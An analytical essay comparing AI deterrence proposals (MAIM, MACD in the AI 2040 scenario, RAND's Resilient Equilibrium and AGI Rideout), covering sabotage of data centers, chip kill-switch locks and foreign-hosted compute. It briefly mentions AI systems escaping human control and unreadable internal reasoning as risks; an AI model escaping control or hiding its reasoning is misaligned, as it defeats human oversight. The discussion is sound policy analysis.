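The authors prefer this arrangement to the main alternatives. One alternative is an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which would try to win the race outright. Hendrycks thinks such a project would be extremely escalatory and impossible to hide, because the data center would be visible to satellites and people would notice several hundred leading researchers disappearing. Another alternative is a voluntary halt. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept one without a way to detect violations and stop them. The capacity for sabotage provides a way to stop them.

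### An understanding not to fortify

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to argue for formal understandings that states will not fortify their data centers. Just as a missile shield threatened a rival's ability to retaliate, a fortified data center would threaten a rival's ability to stop a bid for dominance. A country that builds one may therefore seem to be preparing such a bid. An agreement lets each side avoid causing this alarm without worrying that it will fall behind by holding back.

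A workable agreement would probably restrict where and how data centers are built. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) suggests an international ban on putting them in bunkers or on submarines. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. Inspectors or satellites could check for violations, at least at known sites. They could not easily check a promise to keep computer security weak, and no government would want to make one, because weak security would also help terrorists and criminals.

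Supporters of MAIM want good security against terrorists and other non-state actors. The Center for AI Safety says that developers must guard model weights like classified intelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang emphasize keeping out terrorists more than superpowers, which they consider far harder to keep out. Barnett and Scher describe the resulting requirement as security strong enough to keep AI from spreading to non-state actors but weak enough for countries to observe and sabotage each other's projects. It is doubtful that any real project could stay within those limits.

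### Measures to keep the standoff stable

An escalation ladder ranks hostile acts by severity, so that rivals can judge how far a conflict has gone. MAIM's ladder rises from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centers to wider hostilities. *Superintelligence Strategy* urges governments to make this ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack on an AI project for the start of a war. It says physical strikes are probably unnecessary because milder methods would be enough. Barnett and Scher recommend avoiding large jumps in severity between responses and giving rivals clear ways to de-escalate. This would require governments to discuss openly how they might attack each other's companies, which they have little practice doing.

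Building data centers far from cities would limit the harm from an attack. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance" in nuclear strategy, the practice of aiming weapons at military bases instead of cities. If the data centers also don't share essential services with cities, a rival can disable an AI project without hurting many people, which makes its threat to do so easier to believe. But the victim would also lose less in an attack, so sabotage has to be more reliable to deter it. In the earlier example, the chance of sabotage needed for deterrence rises from 62.5 to 91 percent when a state stands to lose only its project.

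Inspection would help rivals distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that runs ordinary consumer services. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Their precedent is the Treaty on Open Skies, under which countries flew reconnaissance aircraft over each other's territory to build confidence about military activities. They suggest that AI systems could do some of the inspecting, because AI developers and governments have secrets to protect. An AI inspector would examine code inside the facility and report only whether the project complied with the rules. They acknowledge that this is speculative. The state under inspection would control what the AI inspector saw, and would probably know enough about how it worked to look for ways to fool it.

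A joint off-switch would let more than one state halt a project without attacking it. The 2022 discussions included a version based on permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. Two countries could give each other the power to block certain uses of compute, or stop them once started. Using the switch would be much less likely to start a war than bombing a building. But the switch would be inside the other country, which could remove it. The rival would then need to notice in time and still have some other way to stop the project. MACD is meant to address this problem by building the means of destruction into a treaty.

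Hendrycks and Khoja say that the minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaties, while the more stable forms include verification and enforcement. This concedes a good deal, because most of the stability comes from measures that rivals would have to negotiate. The minimal forms are close to what would happen anyway, with spies and military planners secretly preparing to disrupt foreign projects.

### Why the standoff is temporary

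Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will prevent a destabilizing race for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify more reliably. They think the threat of sabotage will itself push states in that direction. Governments have little reason to let inspectors into their AI projects today, but they might prefer inspection to an all-out race in which each side tries to sabotage the other. Negotiated inspection would then gradually replace spying and sabotage.

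In the meantime, Hendrycks expects the United States and China to keep competing in robotics, AI chips and drones. He thinks states might permit superintelligence much later, under conditions they all found acceptable, for example if several of them ran the project together or shared its benefits.

MAIM may also be temporary for technical reasons. Barnett and Scher note that AI projects are probably easy to observe and sabotage now because frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips. If developers learn to do the same work with far fewer chips, rivals will have smaller and less obvious targets. Sabotage could also become less effective with repetition, as each attack uses up a method and teaches the victim what to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja's gradual transition would therefore have to finish before sabotage stops working, and nobody knows when that will be.

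A government that learns its rivals are preparing to sabotage its AI projects might negotiate, or it might hide and harden those projects instead. Hendrycks and Khoja give good reasons for preferring negotiation, but they have less evidence that governments will choose it.

### Preemption instead of retaliation

Critics often object that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney, for example, argue that retaliation would be less reliable and that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these comparisons are misplaced because MAIM depends on preemption. Nuclear retaliation requires a secure second strike and knowledge of who attacked. Under MAIM, a state needs neither, because it disables its rival's project before the project can threaten it. The prospect of failure deters the racing state, regardless of who would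 cause it.

Strategists usually reserve "preemption" for an attack on an enemy who is about to attack. Sabotaging an AI project because of the power it may bring is closer to the preventive attack in Fearon's model. Sabotage under MAIM would therefore follow a possibly mistaken judgment about how close a rival is to superintelligence, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an event that nobody can miss. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. That case shows that states attack weapons programs before they are complete, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

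Hendrycks and Khoja are right that anonymous sabotage can still deter. But they also want states to use escalating interventions to communicate growing discomfort with a rival's project, and anonymous sabotage is less suited to that. Sabotage works as a warning only if the victim can recognize it and tell who did it, and the mildest methods often meet neither condition. A victim that blames a software bug for its failed training run has received no warning, and one that suspects the wrong country may start a different conflict.

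A more basic objection is that sabotage is too small a penalty. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues point out that a state which halts its own program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it may as well race and hope for the best. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it fails to prevent a race. Rivals can reserve their most serious threats for especially dangerous methods, such as intelligence recursion, and so push the racing state toward safer ones. The racing state also has to spend resources on protection that it could have spent on research. These benefits are real, but they only slow and steer a race, whereas MAIM was originally meant to deter any state from starting one.

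Rehman and colleagues also call the threat to sabotage another country's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that those words apply better to a bid for total dominance, and that stopping such a bid is self-defense. They expect international norms to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that many objections to MAIM, including the danger of attacks based on bad intelligence, apply to any race to superintelligence. This is a reasonable answer to critics who compare MAIM with a peaceful world, but not to those who think that protected data centers would make the same race less dangerous.

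### Hardening as a sign of intent

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state reveals its intentions when it hardens its AI projects against attack. If it refuses to negotiate or be transparent, and keeps hardening them despite milder acts of sabotage, its rivals will have ample confirmation that its intentions are hostile and can then justify stronger measures. Hendrycks and Khoja contrast this with a race in which every project is secret and heavily protected, which they expect to produce panic.

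The more often peaceful states would harden their AI projects, the less a rival can infer from seeing a state do it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is planning a bid for dominance. It believes that a state with such a plan would harden 90 percent of the time, and a peaceful state 10 percent of the time. If it then sees its rival hardening, it should raise its estimate to about 69 percent. But if a peaceful state would harden half the time, to protect itself against criminals, terrorists or a third country, the estimate should rise only to about 31 percent.

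The best argument for a formal understanding that states won't fortify their AI data centers is that breaking it would be revealing. A state has many innocent reasons to protect expensive and important infrastructure, so its rivals learn little when it does. They learn more if it had promised not to. However, states would have to reach the understanding before construction. Otherwise, a government that sees fortification as proof of aggression may attack a state that was only afraid of being attacked.

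### Increasing exposure on purpose

Barnett and Scher developed the idea further in May 2025. They say that the stability of a "threat of sabotage" regime, of which MAIM is a version, depends on how well states can see each other's projects, how well they can sabotage them, and how long a state would need to break out, meaning to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If states need two months to detect a violation, one to decide on a response and one to carry it out, the regime can work only if breakout takes more than four months.

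Governments can change all of these quantities. They could improve visibility by agreeing to let each other monitor AI projects. They could lengthen breakout times by dismantling data centers or chip factories, as the signatories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty destroyed warships. Barnett and Scher also ask how to expose AI development to sabotage "by the right actors", and what might be a palatable version of putting bombs under each other's data centers. They are suggesting that states create more vulnerability where there is too little, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang mainly wanted states to avoid reducing the vulnerability that already existed.

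Barnett and Scher do not advocate the regime, though. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as moderate, and they would prefer an internationally coordinated halt. They point out that even if the United States and China convinced each other that neither would seek dominance, both might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. Leaving data centers open to attack would reduce that danger only if each government was willing to sabotage a reckless but not hostile project.

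In 2026 the American discussion moved toward protecting AI projects at home and threatening those abroad. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the AI security field, ranks a national AI deterrence strategy tenth in importance. Under that strategy, the United States would commit to specific responses, such as economic sanctions, if another state stole model weights or attacked American AI infrastructure. MAIM relies on the possibility of such attacks to restrain the United States. The two policies are compatible only if American officials are prepared to treat some sabotage of American projects as legitimate.

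In September, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* that a former national security official had called for the United States to begin preparing drills in response to China's AI development. The headline referred to strikes on Chinese data centers to stop China from reaching artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. MAIM involves this kind of threat, but it would also require the United States to leave its own data centers open to Chinese sabotage, which is much harder for an American official to propose.

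## The case for building vulnerability in by treaty

Under MAIM, AI data centers stay open to sabotage mainly because they are hard to protect and governments refrain from trying. A newer proposal, *AI 2040* (July 2026) by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would have rivals build the vulnerability in. It presents a year-by-year scenario, also called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A would require the AI data centers that each country builds after the deal to be vulnerable to attack, under a scheme called mutually assured compute destruction (MACD).

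### Why a slowdown would need it

In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029, about a year before AI would take over AI research. They ban intelligence recursion to prevent an intelligence explosion, the very rapid improvement that recursion might cause. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the enforcement in *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so both governments could post inspectors there and send every new chip to data centers that the other side audits. Inspectors would use sales records and the size of existing data centers to find an estimated 98.5 percent of the chips already in use. AI companies would also have to publish their research.

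Plan A slows AI mainly by restricting new algorithms, the methods for training and running models, and lets the number of chips keep growing. The extra chips would support rapid economic growth and safety research, but they would also make a broken deal dangerous, because the rivals would be in a faster race than the one they had stopped. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's six authors, gave the example of a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033 it would have many more chips and might be only a month away.

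MACD is a proposed answer to this problem. If the deal collapses, the rivals destroy the data centers they have built since it began, which returns everyone roughly to where they were in 2029. This is a narrower promise than the one MAIM is meant to secure. A state would keep as much compute as it had before the deal and could still start a race with it, but it could not race with the hardware it had added since.

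### Codes, foreign sites and factories

One way to let each country shut down the other's data centers is through the chips. An American chip would run only while it kept receiving a coded "continue" message from China, and a Chinese chip would need the same from the United States. Either government could shut down its rival's data centers by no longer sending the message. The owner could not prevent this by jamming the signal, as it might with an ordinary off-switch, because the chips would stop when they no longer received the message.

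The treaty would have to settle how long each message stays valid. If a message let a chip run for a week, a cheating state could race for up to a week after its rival stopped sending. If a message lasted only an hour, a cut cable or a software fault could shut down much of a country's economy. The owner would also physically possess the chips, so its engineers might find a way to forge the messages or remove the lock.

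The other proposed method is deliberately crude. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, and China would build its in Canada. Mongolia is landlocked between China and Russia, so Chinese troops could get there long before American ones, and Canada is just as easy for the United States to reach. The arrangement resembles Schelling's imaginary kindergartens in Russia, with data centers in place of the children.

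Kokotajlo recommends using both methods, since nearby soldiers are harder to fool than a chip. He has heard some people object that the United States would never build its data centers in Mongolia, and others that politicians would never trust a technical lock that someone might hack. He doesn't know which method would be harder to persuade people to accept.

Exposing the data centers alone would not be enough, as Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a sympathetic critique. A state that kept its chip factories could quickly replace its chips, and one that kept its robots could quickly replace its factories. Plan A therefore confines the factories and robots to special economic zones that the rival could easily destroy. Davidson points out that destroying the zones would destroy most of the physical economy.

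Alexander describes a second purpose for the zones. If two countries' economies started out equal, and one grew by 150 percent a year and the other by 100 percent, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years. Monitoring each other's zones would let rivals hold growth to similar rates.

### What would happen if the deal failed

Kokotajlo imagines the deal failing because a government starts an intelligence explosion and ignores every protest, or because it stops letting others see what its data centers are doing. An unrelated conflict, such as a war over Taiwan, could also end it.

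A government would stop sending messages and move troops into the rival's data centers in the country next door. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck their own chips to keep the enemy from taking them. The rival would presumably do the same in the other host country. Both sides would then have lost their new chips, perhaps without anyone dying.

The sites are on foreign soil so that a rival can act against them without attacking a homeland. Chinese missiles aimed at American data centers in Northern Virginia, just outside Washington, could easily start a world war, whereas Chinese troops who seized a data center in Mongolia would be taking American property far from any American city. Kokotajlo hopes that rivals could use the destruction of compute as a way out of a war, though he admits that it could still lead to one.

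He also wants it to have severe consequences for the government that starts it, so that no government would start it over a tariff dispute. In a lesser dispute, such as one over a training method that looks risky but not catastrophic, states would use diplomacy and trade pressure instead.

The harm from destroying the data centers would grow quickly. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 percent of Americans in the scenario have paid work. Most live on a government dividend tied to compute production. The dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Destroying the data centers would therefore cut off most of the population's income. In that respect, the data centers would resemble the cities that the superpowers left undefended in 1972, and a government might well hesitate to destroy the data centers even after a clear breach.

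### How this differs from MAIM

Under MACD, a treaty would put data centers in places where defending them is impractical. MACD's supporters can therefore accept that a determined state could defend data centers at home, whereas MAIM depends on them being hard to protect.

Breaking out of MACD would also be stronger evidence of a planned bid for dominance than hardening a data center at home. A peaceful state might well harden, but it would have little reason to move troops to Mongolia or tamper with the locks on its chips. The earlier example assumed that a peaceful state would harden 10 percent of the time, and seeing a rival harden raised a government's estimate of the chance of a planned bid to 69 percent. If a peaceful state would break out of MACD only 1 percent of the time, the estimate would rise to about 96 percent.

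MACD would also make the penalty for racing much larger, because a state would lose all the compute it had built since the deal, not just one AI project. In the example from the first section, if that reduced the value of a failed race from 45 to 0, the chance of destruction needed to deter the state would fall from 91 to 50 percent. But the injured side would lose its own compute too, so it might be less willing to act.

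The expected loss on both sides also limits how a government could use its power. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in comments included in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that under MACD, any of two to five actors could cause a worldwide compute shortage, but none could cut off its chosen enemies while sparing itself. He considers this much better than giving a few governments or companies selective control. But his argument depends on the victim being able to strike back. If one side disabled the locks on its own chips and then attacked first, it could keep its compute while the other side lost all of its own.

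MAIM is more flexible, since rivals can escalate gradually and can begin without a treaty. Under MACD, two governments that distrust each other would have to agree, before either builds anything, to give each other a weapon against their whole economies.

*AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that leaders would worry about this weapon more than about AI, because the danger from AI is diffuse and uncertain while the new danger would be concrete. If China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, China might gain by destroying everyone's chips. An unstable American president might destroy them for no good reason. The critique also objects that the plan has almost no procedures for settling disputes short of destruction. In one example from the scenario, a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power, decides whether a training method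 is acceptable.

Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better system. He thinks that openness about research combined with MACD would improve on the present even if governments had to improvise case by case. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why governments would sign. The ABM Treaty had a standing commission for doubtful cases, and the stakes of a misplaced radar were much lower.

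### The stockpile problem

Davidson's main objection is that Plan A builds up the compute that would fuel the intelligence explosion it is meant to prevent. He takes his figures from the authors' own supplements, in which compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to early 2034, and then by a factor of 1.3 to 2 a year until 2040. Compute therefore grows roughly 100-fold by the start of 2033, and close to another 100-fold by 2040. The authors also estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast.

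Two tenfold increases therefore speed it up 25 times (5 × 5), and four speed it up 625 times (5 × 5 × 5 × 5). The table applies this to an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030.

| If the deal breaks down in | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Time it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 | 25 | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 | about 600 | less than a day |

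A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some work, such as an experiment that takes a week to give a result, can't go faster however many chips a project has. Davidson's rule partly allows for this, since ten times the compute brings only five times the speed, but it applies the same ratio at every scale.

Suppose that 5 percent of the year's work, about 18 days, cannot be sped up. The explosion would then take about 32 days in 2033 and 19 days in 2040. On these made-up numbers, growth after 2033 would add little to the danger. Kokotajlo's example, in which a year shrinks to a month, is close to the 2033 figure. A month is still very little time for governments to respond to a broken treaty, so the objection weakens Davidson's numbers more than his argument.

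The stockpile includes algorithms as well as chips. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms as long as they publish them, and an international consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. A cheating state could adopt all the forbidden ones at once. Destroying data centers would not erase this knowledge, so even a perfect MACD would not restore the conditions of 2029. Over the 2030s, more countries and companies would also acquire enough compute and software to start their own intelligence explosion.

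How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without the plan. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, speeding it up can't do much more harm. But if the risk of extinction were 10 percent, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented an explosion, Plan A's stockpile could create a danger that would not have existed. MACD would then have to work very reliably for the plan to be worthwhile.

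### Who would be ahead afterward

Destroying the new data centers would slow down both the United States and China, but it would also shift the balance between them toward the United States. In the scenario, the United States has 35 percent of the world's compute in 2040, China has 20 percent, and other countries have 45 percent. Each also holds a reserve in "cold storage" that MACD does not threaten. The reserves match what countries had before the deal, when the United States had 80 percent and China had 8 percent. The destruction would therefore take the United States from having 1.75 times as much compute as China to having 10 times as much.

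Davidson's rule gives a rough idea of how this would affect a race. If the United States could reach superintelligence in a year with its reserve, China would need five years with its own. With all the compute they had in 2040, the United States would need about a day and China about a day and a half. If China destroyed American compute and lost its own, it would gain a year to negotiate, rebuild or sabotage the American project, but the gap between the two countries would grow from half a day to four years.

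Chinese leaders might accept that if they mainly feared losing control of AI, but they would have much less reason to if they mainly feared American dominance. Forethought notes that China would probably have caught up in algorithms and chip technology by then. Destruction would not undo that, so China would be better off in that respect than before the deal. Davidson worries instead that the deal could fail, nobody would destroy anything, and China would win the race from the stronger position that Plan A gave it.

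The unequal reserves also give the United States a possible motive for ending the deal, since its relative lead would then be much larger. Equal reserves would remove that motive, but the United States would have to give up the lead it had when it signed.

Hidden chips would also become more important. A comment under the follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its authors' estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute before the deal. That would be negligible next to the vast legal data centers of 2040, but once those were gone, a hidden stock at the top of the range would add more than a sixth to China's reserve.

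### Destroying a data center in time

The injured side has to notice a breach soon enough and then destroy the compute before the intelligence explosion is over. Davidson warns that a delay of days could be fatal, and a state that planned its breach would try to cause one. It could disable the locks on its chips in advance, disrupt its rival's armed forces with help from its new AI, and fly in troops to defend the data centers. Meanwhile, it could copy its model weights and research to somewhere safe, so that it would start the next race ahead even if it eventually lost the data centers.

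Davidson suggests forbidding each country from keeping military forces near its own data centers or the country that hosts them. This would be easy for China, which has no bases near Canada. It would be harder for the United States, because its bases in South Korea and Japan might count as too close to Mongolia, and allies who depend on those bases would object.

Governments would also have less time to act as compute grows. In 2030, a week spent seizing a data center would take up about 2 percent of a year-long intelligence explosion. In 2033, by Davidson's figures, it would take up half of a two-week one. By 2040 only the chip locks could work quickly enough, and a competent cheater would have tried to defeat those first. The foreign sites, which the authors value because they are hard to trick, would therefore be most useful in the early years of the deal.

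### A third frontier power

MACD is simplest with two countries. Davidson asks what would happen if Europe caught up with the United States and China. Europe might put some of its data centers within reach of the United States and the rest within reach of China. The United States then couldn't destroy all of Europe's compute by itself. It would have to trust China to destroy the rest, and China might be working with Europe.

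This could become serious, since in Plan A's figures countries other than the United States and China hold 45 percent of all compute in 2040. Suppose those countries act as one bloc, with half their data centers near the United States and half near China. If the bloc and China broke the deal together, the United States could destroy all of China's exposed compute and half of the bloc's. The bloc would still have 22.5 percent of the world's total. China could destroy all the new American compute, leaving the United States with only its reserve from before the deal.

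Chip locks could handle this better than foreign sites, because a chip could require messages from both Washington and Beijing, while a building can stand in only one place. But each added government might also stop the chips by mistake or in anger. If each had a 2 percent chance of doing so in any year, the chance of a shutdown within ten years would be 33 percent with two governments and 64 percent with five.

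### What the host countries want

Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to this. Dave Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the scenario treats them as convenient locations and ignores their sovereignty. He adds that deliberately vulnerable infrastructure does not necessarily bring stability. Kyle Corbitt, whose reaction is in Mowshowitz's collection, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centers in 2030, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz thinks this is one of the easier problems, as long as the arrangement makes economic sense.

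Kokotajlo replies that if Canada refuses, the two sides can choose another country. He expects several to volunteer, because hosting would give them influence over AI that they would otherwise lack. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry, but as a host it could ask for money, the right to see what happens inside the data centers, or ownership of some of them.

He acknowledges that this influence creates a problem. A host could seize or destroy the data centers on its soil, which would make it one more power able to end the deal, and he would not want North Korea to have that ability. He also expects hard bargaining over who may destroy what, and thinks this could plausibly cause the negotiations to fail.

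A host would also need to consent in advance to foreign troops entering its territory. Without that consent, Chinese soldiers taking over American data centers in Mongolia would be invading Mongolia, and American soldiers taking over Chinese data centers in a NATO country would be invading an ally. The rivals would avoid an attack on their own soil by exposing the host to one. A neutral host might accept that risk for enough money, but its later governments would have to accept it as well.

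### Limiting hardware instead

Davidson's alternative is to stop building AI data centers and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, the rivals would have little more compute than when they signed it. They would first have to build more, which takes time and is hard to hide. They would have much less need to leave their data centers open to attack, since there would be no large stockpile of compute to destroy.

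Davidson admits this has two drawbacks. Developers with little compute would be tempted to replace large models that reason in readable text with more efficient ones whose internal reasoning people can't read. Software is also easier to steal than hardware, so advances would leak to secret projects. He would reduce the leaks with better security and with algorithms that work well only on large or specialized hardware.

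Davidson's best argument is that limiting hardware first keeps options open. A government that does so can add data centers later if new software proves too hard to control. One that starts by expanding hardware may discover that rapid, reliable destruction is impossible, and would then have to persuade people to give up enormously valuable data centers and factories. He is unsure which approach is safer overall, so he would begin with the one that is easier to reverse.

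*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* counts Davidson's among the constructive criticisms, and the follow-up post proposes writing a version of the scenario that limits compute, which might be easier to enforce. Kokotajlo, a co-author, called this alternative very reasonable in the 80,000 Hours interview and said he would be happy with it. But he also defended the original scenario. He argued that governments can destroy chips but can't make people forget an algorithm, and he suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely than larger ones to escape control. He added that spare compute would let developers use a safety method even if it took ten times as much compute to train and run their models.

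Kokotajlo is right that software progress is hard to reverse. But his plan has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it involves publishing dangerous algorithms and relying on governments to keep companies from using them.

In the comments on the AI Futures Project's release, one reader proposes limiting hardware further by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them, and the machines that equip those factories. Rebuilding would then take 10 to 20 years, even in a full-speed race. The authors think this might be as good as their plan, but they worry about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would be trivial beside Plan A's data centers, but it could be decisive in a world without any. The reader answers that governments are much better at controlling factories than at judging algorithms. This seems a strong point, because Plan A depends heavily on regulators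 recognizing a dangerous training method in time.

### Pooling compute

Several states could also share control of their compute instead of threatening to destroy each other's. One extension of MAIM would have an international organization oversee this shared control, at first making decisions much as the European Coal and Steel Community did. The Community, founded in the early 1950s, put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four other countries under a common authority, partly to make another war between them impossible.

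A pool would provide the decision procedures that MACD lacks. Members would vote on which uses of compute to allow, so they would not have to choose between complaining and destroying a rival's economy. A pool would also make it easier to accommodate a third frontier power, since the newcomer could join without every existing member needing its own way to destroy the newcomer's data centers.

Shared data centers would still need to be open to attack, because they would stand on some country's territory, and a host that seized them would have everyone's compute. If five members each hosted a fifth of the compute, a member that broke away could take only its own fifth, and the rest could use chip locks to stop it. The others would still need to be able to attack its data centers in case the locks failed.

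Pooling also concentrates power, which Plan A tries to avoid. Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies while others watch, and Kokotajlo wants many companies in many countries to reach the frontier. With pooling, a single organization would control most of the world's AI, and whoever controlled it would have no comparable rival. China and the United States would both object to being outvoted. Giving each member a veto would meet that objection, but a member that had seized its share could then veto any action against itself.

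## The case for protecting data centers instead

MAIM and MACD are both meant to keep the peace by ensuring that a rival can destroy a state's compute. Several strategists, most of them at the American research organization RAND, draw the opposite lesson from the same nuclear history. They think rivals would be safer if attacking an AI project brought little benefit, so states should protect their own data centers and leave each other's alone.

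### Resilient Equilibrium

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), RAND's Michael Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would also watch the other's programs closely, learn to trace attacks to their source, and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. Mazarr puts the most weight on resilience. He would hide and disperse parts of the AI infrastructure, harden the rest, defend it actively against missiles and hackers, and build enough spare capacity to keep working after an attack. He would also prepare society, for instance by training people to run essential services when computer systems fail.

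Mazarr admits that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for pledges to be enough. RAND's game-theory paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* illustrates the problem, beginning with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by cheating, no matter what the other does. Both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but they end up sabotaging each other. Protecting data centers could help by making sabotage less likely to work, so that each country has less to gain from breaking its pledge.

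The strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually. Mazarr expects many small steps, with progress much faster in some fields than in others, and years of work before a discovery becomes a usable weapon. On that view, a rival never reaches a point where it must attack or submit. The more immediate dangers are terrorists who design a pathogen with AI, cyberattacks on power grids, and AI systems that escape human control. Resilience helps with all of these dangers, most of which would not be reduced by threatening a foreign data center.

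A separate RAND report traces the disagreement to whether an early lead in AI would last. If rivals can catch up through imitation and investment, the lead erodes, and a state can tolerate a protected foreign project. If the leader can make its lead permanent, the trailing state may have only one chance to stop it, and a well-protected data center removes that chance. Intelligence recursion is the main reason to fear a permanent lead. Mazarr replies that his strategy would absorb some of the shock even if a sudden brink did appear, but he explains much less about how.

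### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related proposal in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear planning, a force "rides out" an attack if enough of it survives to strike back. Frelinger and Mueller want American AI development to survive the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the same way. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, and to keep its options open afterward. Their strategy does not aim to win the race or slow it down.

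The debate over data centers tends to leave out the second half of their strategy, in which the United States would develop ways to counter the military capabilities that a rival's AI produced. A government that feared AI would make its submarines easy to find could work on quieter submarines and better decoys instead of bombing the rival's data center. In Powell's terms, countermeasures shrink Δ, the shift in power that makes a preventive attack attractive, by making the finished project less decisive. Exposure also shrinks Δ, by letting the weaker state stop the project.

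According to the anonymous blog post *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), Frelinger and Mueller would create a Strategic AI Response Agency to speed up countermeasures and a national intelligence center to monitor foreign AI. The blogger thinks that relying on this center to spot dangerous uses of AI in time contradicts one of their objections to MAIM, their doubt that governments can tell when a rival is close to AGI. The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because a new weapon has to leave the laboratory for factories and test ranges, where spies and satellites can see more, and a countermeasure prompted by a false alarm wastes money without starting a war. But if recursion cut the time between a breakthrough and a weapon to a few weeks, countermeasures would come too late.

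The blogger also doubts Frelinger and Mueller's description of Rideout as relatively cheap, because spare data centers and tighter security would slow down the companies that have to pay for them. Mueller himself acknowledged in 2025, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that a defender pays most of the costs of protection up front, whether or not an attack comes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience can pay for itself, because even a modest advantage in coping with AI accidents could compound into a decisive competitive edge. That argument supports backup power and disaster recovery, which are also useful after an accident, but it does little to justify missile defenses around a data center.

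Mueller points out that an attacker who finds one site well guarded can look for a weaker one, and that denial deters only if attacks are expensive. A rival that can try cheaply has little reason not to, even when its chances are tiny. Ukraine's drone raid on Russian airfields in June 2025 shows how cheap an attempt can be. As *To MAIM or Not to MAIM* recounts, Ukraine claimed to have hit 34 percent of Russia's strategic cruise missile carriers with 117 small drones that probably cost less than $1,000 each. The bombers were parked in the open, so the raid doesn't show that hardening fails, but it does suggest that distance from the border no longer protects large, fixed targets, even in a nuclear-armed country.

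### What survived a first strike

Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. In his account, mutual assured destruction kept the peace because each side had a secure second strike, so neither could gain by attacking first. Under MAIM, striking first is standing policy, and each side constantly prepares to attack the other's AI projects before they mature.

The table compares the 1972 treaty with the three proposals for AI.

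| | Left open to attack | Protected | Who gains by moving first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 treaty | Cities and industry | Missiles, bombers and submarines | Neither side |
| MAIM | AI projects | Model weights, mainly against criminals and terrorists | A rival that attacks early, or a racing state that finishes before the attack |
| MACD | Compute built since the deal | Compute from before the deal | A side that frees its own chips from the locks and then attacks |
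| Resilient Equilibrium and Rideout | As little as possible | AI projects and the forces that AI might threaten | Neither side by attacking, but perhaps the first to build superintelligence |

Supporters of MAIM such as Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it never relied on retaliation. That is true, since Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) defined it from the start as preventive sabotage, though they compared it to mutual assured destruction.

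But the reply makes the 1972 treaty a weaker precedent. The treaty preserved stability by keeping retaliation certain, so if MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, the treaty's record can't show that MAIM would be stable. Still, two hostile powers did agree to limit their defenses, because each saw the other's defenses as a threat, and they kept most of the bargain for 30 years. This is decent evidence that rivals could agree not to fortify data centers, but it is little help in judging whether such an agreement would make them safer.

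The critics overstate their case in one respect. Unlike a surprise attack on missiles, an attack on a data center doesn't destroy the victim's means of hitting back. The victim still has hackers, spies and missiles with which to attack the rival's data centers in return, at least until these come to depend on AI running at the site that was attacked.

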